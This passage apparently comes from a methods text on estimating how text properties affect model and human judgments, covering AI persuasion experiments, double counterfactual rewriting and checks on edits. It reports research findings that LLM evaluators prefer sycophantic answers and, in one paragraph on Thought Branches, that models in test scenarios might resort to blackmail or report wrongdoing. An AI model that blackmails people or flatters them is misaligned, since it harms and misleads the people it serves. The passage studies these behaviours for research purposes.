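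The number of claims stands out as a predictor of persuasion in the regression, but this doesn't show that claims caused the persuasion, because the AI also wrote more and replied faster than people did. Random counting errors matter little, since each point is an average over at least 179 conversations. But if claims were easier to detect in AI messages than in human ones, that would still distort the result.

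The intervention doesn't depend on anyone's count, and it establishes a cause. Without its advantage in length and speed, the AI had no detectable lead. But the limit changed length and speed together, and the number of claims fell as a result, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for strength of argument and for how much they had learned. They felt less understood (by 6.8 points), enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4) and found the AI more human-like (by 7.5).

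The number of claims alone can't easily explain why the restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies about 4.6 claims afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12. If persuasion depended only on the logarithm of the number of claims, and the AI lost its 4.2 points because its claims fell from 37 to 12, then the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval. Either length and speed affect persuasion directly, or the debaters made up for their fewer claims with skill.

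*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, tested the bundled properties separately by changing the AI's instructions one at a time. It reports that the AI became less persuasive when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Neither roughly halving the length of its replies nor removing the instruction to persuade had a comparable effect. This supports the explanation based on claims, although the first change removed facts and reasoning together. Halving the length is also a much milder restriction than the four-fifths cut in the debating experiment.

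### Rewriting one property of a text

When the texts already exist, a researcher can have a language model rewrite them to change one property and keep everything else the same. This is called counterfactual rewriting because the new version represents what the text would have been if that property were different. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used it to study how the politeness of a prompt affects the length of a model's answer. A language model rewrote each prompt in the opposite tone, and the researchers compared embeddings of the two versions. Their similarity was 0.932, where 1 is the maximum. A high similarity doesn't rule out changes other than tone or identify what they were.

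Models tend to tidy up a text while they rewrite it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the resulting bias in *RATE*, using a reward model that scored film reviews. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then tested whether starting with a vowel affected the score, which it should not. When GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points.

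Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the spurious effect disappeared. As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it.

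The same arithmetic applies to the funding proposals. Suppose a researcher tests whether a warm tone affects favour by having a model rewrite cold proposals to be warm. If rewriting also raises their quality by 0.4, comparing the originals with the rewrites gives a spurious effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Having the model rewrite the warm versions back to cold, and comparing the two sets of rewrites, reduces the spurious effect to zero, provided that both sets have the same extra quality.

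Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions:

- **The unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** If warm rewrites gain 0.4 in quality and cold ones only 0.1, a spurious effect of 0.15 remains.
- **The unwanted changes don't alter the effect under study.** This fails if warmth matters more in a clumsy proposal than in a polished one, since both of the versions compared are polished.

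The method can't be used for authorship at all, because a human-written proposal that a model has rewritten twice is no longer human-written.

### Later evidence on rewriting

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, later used the double rewrite to vary length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in chatbot answers. For each property, they collected human preferences on 100 pairs. The language models they tested as evaluators preferred the more sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

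The human judgments show which version people preferred, but not whether the two versions differed in only one respect. One printed example suggests that they sometimes differed in several. The longer version of a sentence about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions cortisol, so it has new facts and more technical language as well as more words.

Models may also react to any edit, whatever its content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because larger paraphrases changed more answers. When they applied this test to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons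 were significant.

A claim that a model is unusually sensitive to something needs this baseline. The baseline matters less for an average effect in one direction, because arbitrary reactions to wording tend to cancel out. In another test, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses. The larger of the two models they tested changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after the swap than after a paraphrase. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit.

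### Checking the edits

Changing a property experimentally still requires a rating, because someone has to judge whether the rewrite changed only what it should. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two OpenAI models to score rewrites out of ten. For ordinary rewrites, GPT-5-mini gave an average of 9.38 for adding a property and 7.97 for removing one. Either these scores are inaccurate, which makes the check unreliable, or rewriting errors may depend on whether a property is being added or removed, which would violate the first assumption of the double rewrite.

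People also find these judgments hard. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8% of rewritten claims to be consistent in meaning with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones (kappa 0.25).

Another way to check a rewrite is to compare results from several subject models. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests models on rewritten benchmark questions, argues that if rewriting made a question harder, more than one model should fail it. One defective question ended in "is the" although every possible answer was plural. This check takes almost no extra work when the experiment already includes several models, but it would miss a flaw that affects only one of them.

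A researcher can also adjust statistically for whatever else the edit changed. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) varied a text by altering the internal activity of the model that wrote it, and they warn that such changes are rarely "surgical". A researcher could control for the side effects with an embedding of each text, but a detailed embedding also shows which texts received the treatment, so no treated and untreated texts have similar embeddings to compare. A cruder embedding avoids this problem but misses some side effects. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control, which made the estimates considerably more accurate in simulations.

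### What experimental control costs

Tightly matched texts may be unlike anything the subject model would normally encounter. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits to models' own reasoning in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from another model or context, changed the model's behaviour relatively little. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point changed its plan more often. The artificial sentences often didn't fit, and the model ignored them or quickly reversed course. So if an awkward edit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the property doesn't matter.

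Some properties also can't be varied alone. In the persuasion experiment, the researchers could have made the AI wait 92 seconds before sending a long message, or write long messages with few claims. Putting many claims into short messages is hardly possible, because the restricted AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation, and fitting in 37 claims would take a new one every nine or ten words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites similar difficulties in other work, where prompts for different persuasive styles also changed the length of the text, and limiting the length could make the text less persuasive.

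Even a simple property like length can be hard to set. The models in the persuasion study followed word limits only loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues reset the target every day to bring the models' average message length closer to the debaters'. If the goal is 51 words and the first 40% of messages average 60, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45. This matches the averages, but individual messages can still differ in length.

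### When a rated covariate is the better choice

A rating is often the only option when a study needs the text as it was originally written. Arena's voters, for example, respond to what chatbots actually wrote, and a ranking based on edited answers would not describe those chatbots. Similarly, a researcher comparing human-written proposals with model-written ones can match them on length and topic, but they will still differ in quality. If the researcher edited them to make their quality equal, they would no longer be solely the work of the person or the model.

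Ratings are also more practical for a first look at many properties. Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of 15 features of a question at once. Covering every combination of 15 two-level features by editing would take 32,768 versions of each question, many of them absurd. A researcher could use ratings to find the features that seem to matter most and then test those by editing.

When the experimenter assigns the treatment at random, a rating made beforehand can still make the estimate more precise. A rating made after an edit is more useful as a check on whether the edit worked than as a control, because the rated property may be a mediator.

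Researchers can also use edited texts to improve the ratings of natural ones. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) had panels of 11 to 20 small models score texts before and after changes to features such as formatting and length. They then reduced the influence of whatever moved the scores when only those features changed. The edits can expose errors that all the raters share. Compared with the best existing way of combining the scores, the method reduced the average error by 27% on a set of Yelp reviews and by 2.5% to 5% on five other datasets. It can correct only for features that the researcher has thought to edit, and it assumes that the edits leave quality unchanged.
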